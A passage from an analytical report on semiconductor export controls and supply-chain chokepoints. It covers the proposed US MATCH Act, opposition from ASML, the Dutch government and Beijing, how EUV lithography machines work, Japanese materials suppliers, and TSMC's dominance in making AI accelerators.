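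This argument gives the MATCH Act less support than it seems to. China already has fabs that make AI chips, so the effect of a ban depends on whether those fabs keep needing foreign machines. If a total ban led China to build a complete toolmaking industry, the world would have two separate supply chains, and foreign governments would know much less about one of them. Belfield's treaty would also lose its main inducement, because China would not need permission to import chips if it made enough good ones itself. But a ban that kept Chinese output low for a decade would leave fewer chips to track. Barnett's plan also requires the United States and China to trust each other enough to agree to inspections of each other's data centres, and a long fight over export controls would make that harder.

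### The case against a total ban

ASML mainly argues that a ban would speed up the Chinese competition it is supposed to prevent. Roger Dassen, the company's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that limits on immersion machines might slow China down but would not stop it from building its own, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Dutch members of parliament made a similar point in a letter to Congress, as The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has money at stake. Dassen's concession that limits might slow China down matters because many supporters of the MATCH Act would be content with a delay.

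*The Economist* describes one way the ban could backfire. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, expects that if ASML had to stop servicing machines in China, many would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own lithography machines. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese engineers can already dismantle a scanner if they are willing to sacrifice one, so the staff would probably be the greater gain. The latest version of the bill reduces this risk because, according to Eastland, it requires American permission for servicing instead of forbidding it. But if Washington rarely gave permission, the effect would be much the same as a ban.

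The value of a delay depends partly on when it comes. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies would match ASML's immersion machines in 2035 under the present rules, but in 2031 under a total ban that began in 2027. Chinese fabs would go four years without new immersion machines, and ASML would face a Chinese competitor in other countries four years sooner. FDD Action wants to stop China from contesting American leadership in AI "from 2027 onward", so it would probably accept that trade-off. A Dutch minister who expects to need ASML's position in the 2030s would not, so the two could disagree about the bill even if they agreed on the dates.

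Opponents of further cuts also say that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western and Japanese toolmakers ahead. Dassen estimated that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML expects revenue of €44–45 billion in 2026, so the lost revenue would be more than €6 billion. Its service revenue in China is usually put at only $1–1.5 billion, so Dassen's estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines.

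Other customers might buy some of the machines that China no longer could, since ASML expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned capacity, according to *ASML Aktie*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck. The research argument is therefore fairly weak while the AI boom lasts, though it would be stronger in a slump. ASML also could not replace its income from maintaining machines already in China by selling that work to someone else.

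The harm to the supply of ordinary chips is a better argument against such a broad ban. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. *The Economist* warns that without new DUV machines China could not expand that production, and that supplies of older memory chips would tighten while memory prices are already soaring. Licences for factories that make only ordinary chips would reduce the damage. But the same machines can print both ordinary and advanced chips, so the licensing office would have to find out what each factory really makes. The sponsors proposed a countrywide ban because of this problem.

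The Dutch government prefers case-by-case licences and insists on issuing them itself. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, accuses Washington of a double standard for still allowing some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding that its allies tighten their controls. Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, quotes him as saying "That doesn't add up." The same defence bill in Congress would partly address his complaint by blocking sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others of that class for at least 18 months. It would not rule out sales of the older H200, which Washington has allowed case by case.

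The European Commission agrees with the Dutch about who should decide. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as The Straits Times reported in *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He also said that European controls are effective and that "there is no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). His point about leakage does not address the main complaint of the bill's sponsors, which is about sales that European law allows.

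Some Europeans favor easing the existing controls. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, describes one such proposal, intended to help ASML win more of the Chinese market and relieve the pressure from state-backed rivals there. Clingendael does not endorse the idea, and warns that European governments would first have to decide how closely to align with Washington. The proposal rests on the same assumption as ASML's argument, that Chinese fabs with access to ASML's machines will put less money into domestic ones. Moolenaar assumes that Beijing will build up its own toolmakers regardless.

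### Beijing's position

China's government says the bill abuses export controls and intrudes on other countries' sovereignty. After a House committee approved it in April 2026, the Commerce Ministry said that the United States was stretching the concept of national security and that the bill would seriously disrupt the global chip supply chain. The ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact*. Beijing has also called the proposal "technological terrorism".

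*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explains the complaint about sovereignty, which is that Washington has no monopoly on chipmaking equipment and would be using its own laws to dictate policy to other countries that make it. Chinese scholars quoted in the state-run press add that customers could lose the use of equipment they have already paid for, and that restrictions only give Chinese companies more reason to overcome their weaknesses.

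Beijing's opposition to restrictions is mild evidence that a ban would work in the short run, since Beijing would have less reason to fight restrictions that made China stronger. The most likely explanation is that they would hurt Chinese fabs now and help Chinese toolmakers later, as Dassen also suggests. But governments also object to foreign interference on principle, and Beijing gains from any quarrel between Washington and its allies.

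China has some legal basis for its threat to retaliate. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations allowing countermeasures against foreign laws that are unlawfully applied outside the countries that made them. According to IO+, decrees adopted this year also threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then be punished in China for obeying American law or in the United States for breaking it. China could also limit exports of critical raw materials, which would hurt European companies outside the chip industry.

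China has recently retaliated mostly against the government that provoked it. In August 2026, after two American agencies imposed restrictions, it tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and took measures against six American organisations. The Commerce Ministry called this response restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Sjoerdsma sees no sign of retaliation against the Netherlands because Beijing treats the bill as an American matter, according to a second AktienCheck article titled *ASML Aktie* (2026). But when the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, Beijing did hit European industry. The Netherlands may therefore risk more by matching the American controls than by letting Washington impose them, which is the opposite of what the MATCH Act's sponsors want.

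### Questions of fact behind both disputes

The dispute over sales to China and the dispute over who holds power turn on the same five questions.

1. **How replaceable is each step?** Bargaining power depends on this, and so does a ban, which works only if Chinese buyers cannot find another seller or another method.
2. **How soon would customers feel a stoppage?** Machines keep running after sales end, and fabs can stockpile both machines and parts. FDD Action says a servicing ban would take a few years to make China's machines obsolete, while IO+ says that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months, without giving a source. The longer it takes, the more time the other side has to adapt, and the weaker the threat.
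3. **Who has legal authority?** If American law can stop ASML's sales without Dutch consent, the Dutch government has little to sell in a negotiation, and Congress can close the gaps without it. If ASML could safely follow Dutch law instead, the MATCH Act would depend on persuasion.
4. **What does past bargaining show?** Supplying countries have been making concessions to Washington since at least 2019. Evidence that they got something in return would support the view that they have power of their own, and would give them a reason to cooperate again.
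5. **Do controls hasten substitution?** China wanted its own chipmaking machines before the controls began, so the growth of its toolmakers does not by itself show that the controls caused it. If they did, each new restriction weakens the supplying countries' hold over China, and perhaps over other customers who could later buy Chinese machines.

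## Lithography: Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese materials

The first of the five questions is replaceability, and the supplying countries' strongest case for being hard to replace is in lithography. The Netherlands sells the machines, which need German mirrors, an American-built light source and a set of Japanese materials and tools to print anything. Some of those inputs would be about as hard to replace as the machines themselves.

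### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The machine therefore works in a near-vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

1. A generator melts tin and shoots it across a chamber as droplets about 25 micrometres wide, some 50,000 of them a second.
2. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens it into a disc, and a much stronger one turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons.
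3. The plasma gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light and focuses it into the rest of the machine.
4. More mirrors shape the beam into a narrow strip and direct it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, and its pattern is made of a material that absorbs EUV light.
5. Six further mirrors, the projection optics, shrink the reflected image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer.
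6. The mask and the wafer ride on stages that move in opposite directions, so that the strip of light sweeps across the whole pattern. The wafer stage floats on magnetic fields. After each sweep it moves the wafer along to print the next area.

Each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, half the wavelength of the light, so the weak reflections from all the pairs add up. But even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. If the light reflects off eleven surfaces between the collector and the wafer, about 2% of it (0.7¹¹) arrives.

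Because of these losses, a stronger light source lets a chipmaker produce more. A newcomer would have to match ASML's machines, which keep getting faster. The newest standard model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, partly because of a stronger source, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. In April 2025 the company demonstrated a 1,000-watt source for the first time.

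### Resolution

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = *k*₁ × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, which for a dense pattern of lines is the width of one line. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else the chipmaker can adjust, such as the angle of the light and the chemistry of the resist. For dense lines, *k*₁ cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, because below that the optics would capture too little of the light scattered by the mask to form an image.

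| Machine | Wavelength | NA | λ / NA | Limit at *k*₁ = 0.25 | Resolution that ASML advertises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 25 nm | 6 nm | 8 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but the first EUV machines improved resolution only about three and a half times, because the film of water in a DUV immersion machine raises its numerical aperture to 1.35, about four times theirs. The higher aperture also helps to explain how far multiple patterning can take chipmakers that have only immersion machines.

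High-NA machines are the next generation and have wider optics. ASML expects them to enter high-volume manufacturing in 2027, and Samsung and TSMC committed to using them in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

High-NA machines suit AI accelerators less well than the formula suggests. A standard scanner prints an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres at once, or 858 square millimetres, while a high-NA machine prints half that. Rubin's dies nearly fill the standard area, so each would need two exposures joined with great precision. Memory dies and phone processors are much smaller and fit easily within the high-NA area.

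DUV machines will stay in use alongside both kinds of EUV because they still print most of the layers in a chip. A fab that lost its supply of immersion DUV machines could not expand, however many EUV machines it had.

### The makers of the parts

ASML assembles EUV machines in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, and buys about 80% of its bill of materials from outside suppliers. It makes the droplet generator and the plasma chamber in San Diego, at Cymer, a company it bought in 2013. The laser amplifiers come from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment arm of Zeiss.

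Some of these suppliers would be easier to replace than others. Mitsubishi Electric of Japan once supplied similar laser amplifiers to Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that tried to develop its own EUV light source. Gigaphoton never brought the source into production, but the attempt suggests that a second company could learn to make Trumpf's part. Gigaphoton already competes with Cymer to sell lasers for DUV machines.

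ASML tells its investors that Zeiss is its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can make. It warns that if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a prolonged period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." This warning is unusually blunt, though companies tend to describe every conceivable risk in their disclosures to investors.

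Zeiss also depends on ASML, the only buyer of its EUV optics. The two companies have an exclusive arrangement, so a rival could not simply order mirrors from Zeiss, and ASML owns just under a quarter of Zeiss SMT. Germany's position is therefore technically as strong as that of the Netherlands.

China also supplies rare earths used in ASML's machines, mainly in their magnets. ASML began preparing for Chinese export limits in early 2024 and had seen no material effect on customers by the time of its 2025 report.

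### How ASML became the only seller

The Dutch electronics company Philips and the equipment maker ASM International founded ASML in 1984, when Nikon and Canon of Japan were overtaking the American companies that had led lithography. Japanese and American researchers were already experimenting with printing with very short-wavelength light.

In 1997 Intel organised a consortium of American chipmakers, EUV LLC, which paid about $250 million for research at three US national laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia). The chipmakers needed a company to turn the results into a product, and the strongest candidates were foreign. The US government was wary of Nikon, since Japan had been America's main rival in chips, but it let ASML join in 1999 after the company made commitments about research, manufacturing and purchasing in the United States. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon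 Valley Group, an American lithography company that also had access to the consortium's work.

Washington's influence over ASML rests more on the parts the company makes in San Diego than on that licence, which commentators often cite as its source. The licence is probably a weak basis today, because American patents normally last 20 years from filing and those from the consortium's years have expired.

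After getting the licence, ASML took almost two more decades to deliver a machine that could work in a factory. The light source was far too weak for most of that time. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy up to 23% of ASML's shares and contribute €1.38 billion to its research. ASML then bought Cymer to speed up work on the light source. Nikon built an EUV prototype and gave up, and Canon never sold an EUV machine. ASML shipped its first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018.

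ASML gained its monopoly by combining American science, German optics and its customers' money, and by continuing to fund development through a long period when nobody else was willing to. A government could fund a second supplier, but it would have more trouble finding customers willing to spend years debugging a worse machine while ASML's was on sale.

The market's limited size also discourages rivals. ASML sold €11.6 billion of EUV systems in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. A newcomer that took half of those sales would have €5.8 billion in revenue, compared with the €4.7 billion ASML spent on research and development that year. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because ASML's research budget also covers its older machines and measuring tools, but it helps explain why chipmakers paid to help one company succeed.

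### Output, prices and orders

Commentators' figures for EUV machines range from about 40 to 70 a year. Most of the spread can be explained from ASML's own numbers, because some figures count sales, others count capacity, and they cover different years.

| Year | EUV machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | Sales recognised, including 2 high-NA |
| 2025 | 48 | Sales recognised, including 4 high-NA |
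| 2026 | around 65 | Planned capacity, without high-NA |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned capacity, 30% more than in 2026 |
| 2028 | about 110 | A further 30%, still under study in July 2026 |

The sales figures come from ASML's *Financial performance*, the financial part of its 2025 annual report. The capacity for 2026 and the percentages come from the second-quarter results that ASML (2026) published in July, and the totals for 2027 and 2028 are calculated from them. Sales can lag behind deliveries because ASML sometimes ships a machine before final testing to save time, and then usually books the sale only when the customer has accepted it.

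A reasonable estimate is that ASML will sell about 70 EUV machines of both kinds in 2026. ASML expects EUV revenue to grow by more than 45% this year, and it sold 17 EUV systems for €4.1 billion in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). At that average price, 45% growth would mean about 70 machines.

The average price of an EUV machine was about €240 million in both 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. High-NA machines cost more. ASML sold two more of them in 2025 than in 2024 and earned about €0.7 billion more from them, which implies a price of roughly €350 million each. Standard EUV machines would then average about €230 million.

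At 220 wafers an hour, an EUV machine that never stopped would make about 1.9 million passes a year. If maintenance and slower exposures halve that, and each wafer needs 20 EUV layers, one machine supports roughly 4,000 finished wafers a month. The real number depends on the chip and the fab, but an additional machine clearly matters even to a company of TSMC's size.

Demand is well ahead of supply. ASML took €28 billion of new orders in 2025, almost half of them in the last quarter (ASML, 2026). It ended the year with a backlog of €38.8 billion, of which €25.5 billion was for EUV, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. At 2025 prices, the EUV backlog is about 105 machines, or a year and a half of production at this year's rate. ASML's July release gives no figure for new orders, so the backlog at the end of 2025 is the best available measure of demand.

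Demand has risen since then, so ASML expects a shortfall in 2027 and 2028. Customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Some want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

ASML can carry out its current expansion plans without building new clean rooms, according to a transcript of its July call published by the Taiwanese investor site StatementDog (*艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Its suppliers, above all Zeiss, are more likely to limit the expansion.

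A long order queue gives ASML more bargaining power over any single customer, because others would take that customer's machines. But ASML has few customers, and two of them provided 38% of its revenue in 2025. A lasting break with a major customer would seriously harm both companies.

### Servicing and remote access

EUV machines degrade with use. Each tin droplet leaves residue, and although hydrogen gas carries most of it away, some settles on the collector mirror and reduces the light it reflects. Technicians regularly replace the collector, the droplet generator and other parts. DUV machines are simpler, but their lasers and optics also degrade. Alignment drifts in both kinds of machine, and a layer printed a few nanometres out of place can ruin the chip.

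ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, many of them stationed near its customers' fabs. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue.

Upgrades have become a substitute for new machines. When ASML upgrades eight installed EUV machines from about 160 wafers an hour to 220 each, the customer gains as much capacity as three more of the old machines would provide. A customer cut off from ASML would therefore lose these upgrades as well as new deliveries, even if its existing machines kept running.

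About 95% of the lithography systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The oldest, a DUV model from the early 1990s, should last until at least 2035, because ASML has redesigned electronic parts that suppliers no longer make and has reverse-engineered components whose documentation was lost. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other companies to do it.

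This suggests that a skilled outsider could keep some older machines going, which weakens the case for a servicing ban as a quick way to stop China's DUV fleet. It is much less relevant to EUV machines, which consume specialised parts, such as coated mirrors, that have only one source.

Modern scanners record the state of their lasers, stages and optics. Engineers use these records to find and sometimes predict faults, and ASML says it now uses AI to help. How much data leaves the plant depends on the customer. Chipmakers guard their production recipes closely and usually control outside connections to their equipment. Neither they nor ASML has published much about what data ASML can access remotely.

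In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reportedly reassured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. The companies declined to comment, and nobody has publicly demonstrated such a shutdown or confirmed how it would work. TSMC's chairman at the time had said in 2022 that an invasion would make its factories inoperable, but he attributed this to their dependence on outside materials, software and engineers.

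If ASML can shut down its machines remotely, it has more power than a company that can only stop deliveries, since it could switch off capacity that its customers already own. It could hardly use that power in a trade dispute, because other customers would disconnect their machines from ASML and some would start paying for a second supplier. The shutdown was reportedly meant to deny the machines to an invading army, and in that case the reaction of other customers would not matter.

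### Japanese materials and tools

Japan no longer sells the most advanced scanners, but every wafer that enters one has already passed through Japanese equipment and usually carries Japanese chemicals. Buyers could find some of the five main inputs outside Japan much more easily than others.

| Input | Main Japanese suppliers | Alternatives outside Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for EUV | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm | Partial: Dongjin Semichem (South Korea); dry resist from Lam Research (United States) |
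| Coating and developing tools for EUV | Tokyo Electron | None of the same standard |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | None in large volumes; S&S Tech (South Korea) is trying |
| EUV mask inspection with 13.5-nanometre light | Lasertec | None with the same light; KLA (United States) sells other methods |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumco | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) |

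Silicon wafers are the weakest of these positions. The Japanese companies have the largest share, but three substantial competitors in other countries make wafers in the size advanced fabs use. If Japanese supply stopped, these competitors could not replace it at once, and a fab would need months to test a new supplier's wafers.

Photoresist is harder to replace because each formula is tuned to a particular machine and layer. It also spoils within months, so fabs cannot store years of supply. EUV photoresist was one of the three materials in Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea. South Korean buyers reportedly turned to a Belgian plant that JSR, a Japanese company, ran with a research institute, outside the reach of Japanese export procedures. Dongjin Semichem later developed a resist that Samsung reportedly began to use. The Korean response took a few years and covered only part of the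 need.

Since then a Japanese state-backed fund has bought JSR, in 2024, which gives Tokyo more say over at least one supplier.

The track that coats and develops each wafer is joined to the scanner, and wafers pass between the two automatically. Some resists change within minutes of exposure, so the track has to keep pace with the scanner and control the temperature precisely. Tokyo Electron supplies virtually all the tracks that fabs use with EUV machines. A fab in a dispute with Tokyo Electron could turn to its main competitor, Screen, but Screen is also Japanese, so switching would not help in a dispute with the Japanese government.

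A mask blank is the unpatterned plate that a mask maker starts with. An EUV blank is a piece of glass that barely expands when heated, coated with at least 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. A bump a few nanometres high can spoil the same spot on every die the mask prints, so the coating must be almost free of defects. Japan's Hoya and AGC have spent many years learning to make such coatings, and no company elsewhere sells comparable blanks in quantity. This makes blanks one of Japan's strongest positions in the supply chain.

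Lasertec's tools inspect finished masks with EUV light, which reveals flaws buried under the surface that longer wavelengths can miss. No other company sells such a tool for patterned masks. Chipmakers could work without Lasertec's tool by inspecting masks with KLA's equipment, or by printing a test wafer and looking for defects that repeat in every die, as they had to before the tool went on sale in 2019. They would find problems later and waste more wafers, but they could still produce chips.

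By the three tests for a chokepoint, tracks and mask blanks come close to ASML's position. Mask inspection fails because workarounds exist, and wafers fail because they have substitutes. Photoresist falls in between, and Japan's position in it is weakening.

### Alternatives outside China

Nikon is the only established maker of immersion scanners besides ASML, but it sells far fewer. ASML plans capacity for around 130 this year. Nikon says it is developing a new model that would fit more easily into fabs that use ASML's machines, which could give chipmakers a real second source for DUV by the end of the decade, at least for expansion. Nikon has no EUV machine on sale. If the Netherlands refused to sell DUV machines, the effect would depend a good deal on Nikon's spare capacity and on whether Japan joined the refusal.

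In 2023, Canon launched a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. Canon says the machine can print lines 14 nanometres wide, close to the resolution of standard EUV, without EUV's mirrors or plasma. But the stamp touches every area it prints, so particles can damage both the stamp and the wafer. The stamp's pattern must also be the same size as the printed pattern, which makes it harder to produce than an EUV mask, whose pattern is four times larger than the printed image.

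Memory makers have tested nanoimprint because memory chips can tolerate some defects by switching in spare cells. A processor the size of Rubin is much less tolerant of defects. Nanoimprint might eventually replace EUV for some memory-chip layers, but it is unlikely to produce AI processors soon.

xLight, one of the American start-ups working on new light sources, wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and feed it to several scanners at once. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department announced plans to invest up to $150 million in the company. If the accelerator worked, it would replace the tin, the laser and the chamber, which come from San Diego and Trumpf. Customers would still need ASML's scanner and Zeiss's mirrors, so American chipmakers would remain just as dependent on the Netherlands, although the Netherlands would depend less on one American-made part.

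Another American start-up, Substrate, is trying to replace the whole machine. It uses an accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and in October 2025 it published images of very fine printed features. Making a few good patterns in a laboratory is much easier than printing hundreds of wafers an hour with each layer aligned to the last. The EUV consortium had convincing laboratory results about 17 years before ASML delivered a production machine. Substrate may go faster because it can buy better simulation software and components, but there is no evidence yet that it can manufacture chips.

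A rival might find trained people more easily than ASML's reputation suggests. ASML says that engineers with the skills it needs are scarce and that it has to train them itself. But 52% of its employees have been with the company for less than five years, so an organisation that already knows how to do the work can teach much of it fairly quickly, though building such an organisation is the hard part for a newcomer.

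### Signs that these positions are weakening

A good sign that ASML had a serious competitor would be a large chipmaker using another company's machine for a critical layer in a product it sold, and then ordering more. No chipmaker has done this with a rival EUV machine, including the Chinese prototype. A rival's announcement or a laboratory image would be weak evidence.

Chipmakers could also come to need less lithography. ASML lists this among its risks and names Applied Materials and KLA as competitors whose products support complex patterning. Applied Materials sells a tool that stretches printed features after exposure and can replace a second EUV step. If a new generation of chips needed fewer EUV exposures per wafer than the last, ASML's position would weaken even if it remained the only seller. But memory makers are currently adding EUV layers.

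The shortage of ASML's lithography machines may create rivals. Customers who cannot get enough ASML machines before 2029 have a stronger reason to try Nikon's scanners, finance Canon's improvements or pay for a start-up's prototype. ASML is interested in raising capacity beyond its plans for 2028 partly to guard against this. A rise in Nikon's share of immersion scanners sold to Taiwan, South Korea or the United States would be an early sign of growing competition, and would appear in company accounts.

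Lam Research's dry resist could weaken Japan's position in lithography. It goes onto the wafer as a vapour and can also be developed with a dry process, so a fab would need neither liquid resist nor a track for layers that use it. Lam said in early 2025 that a leading memory maker had chosen the technology for production. If Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC adopted it for most EUV layers, Japan would lose much of its hold over both inputs to an American company.

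## Fabrication: Taiwan and its possible replacements

TSMC makes almost every AI accelerator. Its lead comes from long practice in making large chips with few defects, and from customers who have designed their chips around its processes. EUV scanners alone cannot explain the lead, because ASML sells the same ones to Samsung and Intel.

### Why customers stay with TSMC

A new process starts with many defects. Engineers test the wafers, trace each fault to a step in production, adjust that step and test again. The more wafers a fab runs, the faster its engineers learn, so the foundry with the most orders tends to improve fastest. TSMC usually begins a generation with phone chips, which are small enough to sell at a profit while defects are still common. It has made 3-nanometre chips in volume since the end of 2022, but Nvidia did not use that generation in a data-centre accelerator until Rubin,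 in 2026.

A chip designed for TSMC cannot be made at another foundry without changes. Each foundry gives its customers its own design kit, with rules for the shapes on the chip and models of how the transistors behave. Suppliers also test licensed blocks, such as memory cells and data links, on one process at a time. A designer who changes foundry has to redo the layout, find new versions of these blocks, order new masks and test the chip again.

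On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, said that customers need two or three years to make full use of a new process and, once they have approved a product, another one or two years to raise production. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he put the total at about five years.

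Wei has an interest in making a move sound slow. Customers can reduce the cost of moving by switching when they start a new design, as Nvidia has done. In 2020 it moved production of its main gaming chips to Samsung, including one of 628 square millimetres, while TSMC made the data-centre chip of the same generation. Nvidia returned to TSMC for the next generation of gaming chips. Samsung has therefore made large dies for Nvidia in quantity, though on an older process.

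Trust matters because customers show a foundry their designs years before the products go on sale. TSMC sells no chips of its own, while Samsung sells phones and processors, and Intel competes with Nvidia and AMD. Customers also have to trust TSMC not to exploit a shortage. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly multiply prices, because customers could not survive it. TSMC can afford this restraint because its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

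The cost of keeping up has driven out smaller competitors. TSMC spent $167 billion on plant and equipment in the five years to 2025, and its budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. Samsung's foundry had sales of $3.26 billion in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). At that rate, TSMC's 2026 budget is nearly five times Samsung's annual foundry sales. Samsung can draw on its profits from memory, but UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries of the United States both stopped pursuing smaller processes in 2018.

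TSMC may not spend the whole budget this year. It had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of the range, it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the last quarter, compared with $15.7 billion in the second.

### How defects change the cost of a large chip

The earlier yield formula also gives the cost of each flawless die. If a wafer costs *W*, holds *N* dies of area *S* and has a defect density of *D*, then

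cost per flawless die = *W* / (*N* × e^(−*SD*))

Suppose a wafer costs $20,000, roughly TSMC's price for its 3-nanometre process, according to press reports. It holds about 64 Rubin-sized dies, or about 640 phone-chip dies an eighth as large. The defect densities below are illustrative.

| Defects per 1,000 mm² | Flawless large dies per wafer | Cost of each large die | Cost of each small die |
|---|---|---|---|
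| 0.5 | 43 | $466 | $33 |
| 1 | 29 | $695 | $35 |
| 2 | 13 | $1,548 | $38 |
| 4 | 3 | $7,667 | $47 |

When the defect density rises from one to two, the large die costs 2.2 times as much and the small die only about 11% more. A foundry can therefore be competitive in phone chips and far behind in accelerators.

The extra $850 or so per die would not deter Nvidia by itself, since its accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The lost output is a bigger problem, because a foundry that gets 13 good dies from a wafer instead of 29 needs more than twice as many machines to produce the same number, and the best scanners are scarce.

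Spare circuits narrow the cost gap. If a die could tolerate any defect in half of its area, the yield would be e^(−*SD*/2), or 67% at a defect density of one and 45% at a density of two. The weaker foundry's cost would then be 1.5 times as high instead of 2.2. Nvidia's designers can partly make up for a worse process, but they have to devote silicon to circuits that may never be used.

### Where TSMC makes AI chips

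TSMC's 72.5% share of foundry revenue includes old processes, and its share of advanced work is higher. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If wafers account for about 85% of its $40.2 billion in total sales, advanced wafers earned around $26 billion. Even if all of Samsung's foundry revenue came from advanced processes, which it did not, TSMC would have 89% of the two companies' combined advanced revenue. This rough estimate leaves out China's SMIC and the chips that Intel makes for itself.

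TSMC's share of AI accelerator production is close to 100%. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC now reports 68% of its revenue under "high-performance computing," which includes processors for ordinary computers and networking chips as well as AI chips, though the figure is often quoted as its AI business.

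Most of this work happens in Taiwan. The dates below come mainly from the two calls and from two Taiwanese accounts of TSMC's October call, NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) and 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026).

| Place | Process | Volume production | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 5/4 nm and 3 nm | Now; more 3 nm fabs in the first half of 2027 and of 2028 | Nearly all current models, including Rubin |
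| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Since late 2025; capacity to more than double in 2027 | Later models |
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | Some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | Possible from then |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and below | 2028 at the earliest | Possible from then |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 12 to 28 nm | Since late 2024 | None; it makes chips for cameras and cars |
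| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 | Possible from then |

Until the third quarter of 2027, every 3-nanometre chip that TSMC sells will come from Taiwan. These chips brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other generation, according to 周. Arizona contributes little at present. When TSMC announced its first fab there in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month, about an eighth of the 165,000 that Zeng reported for TSMC's 3-nanometre output.

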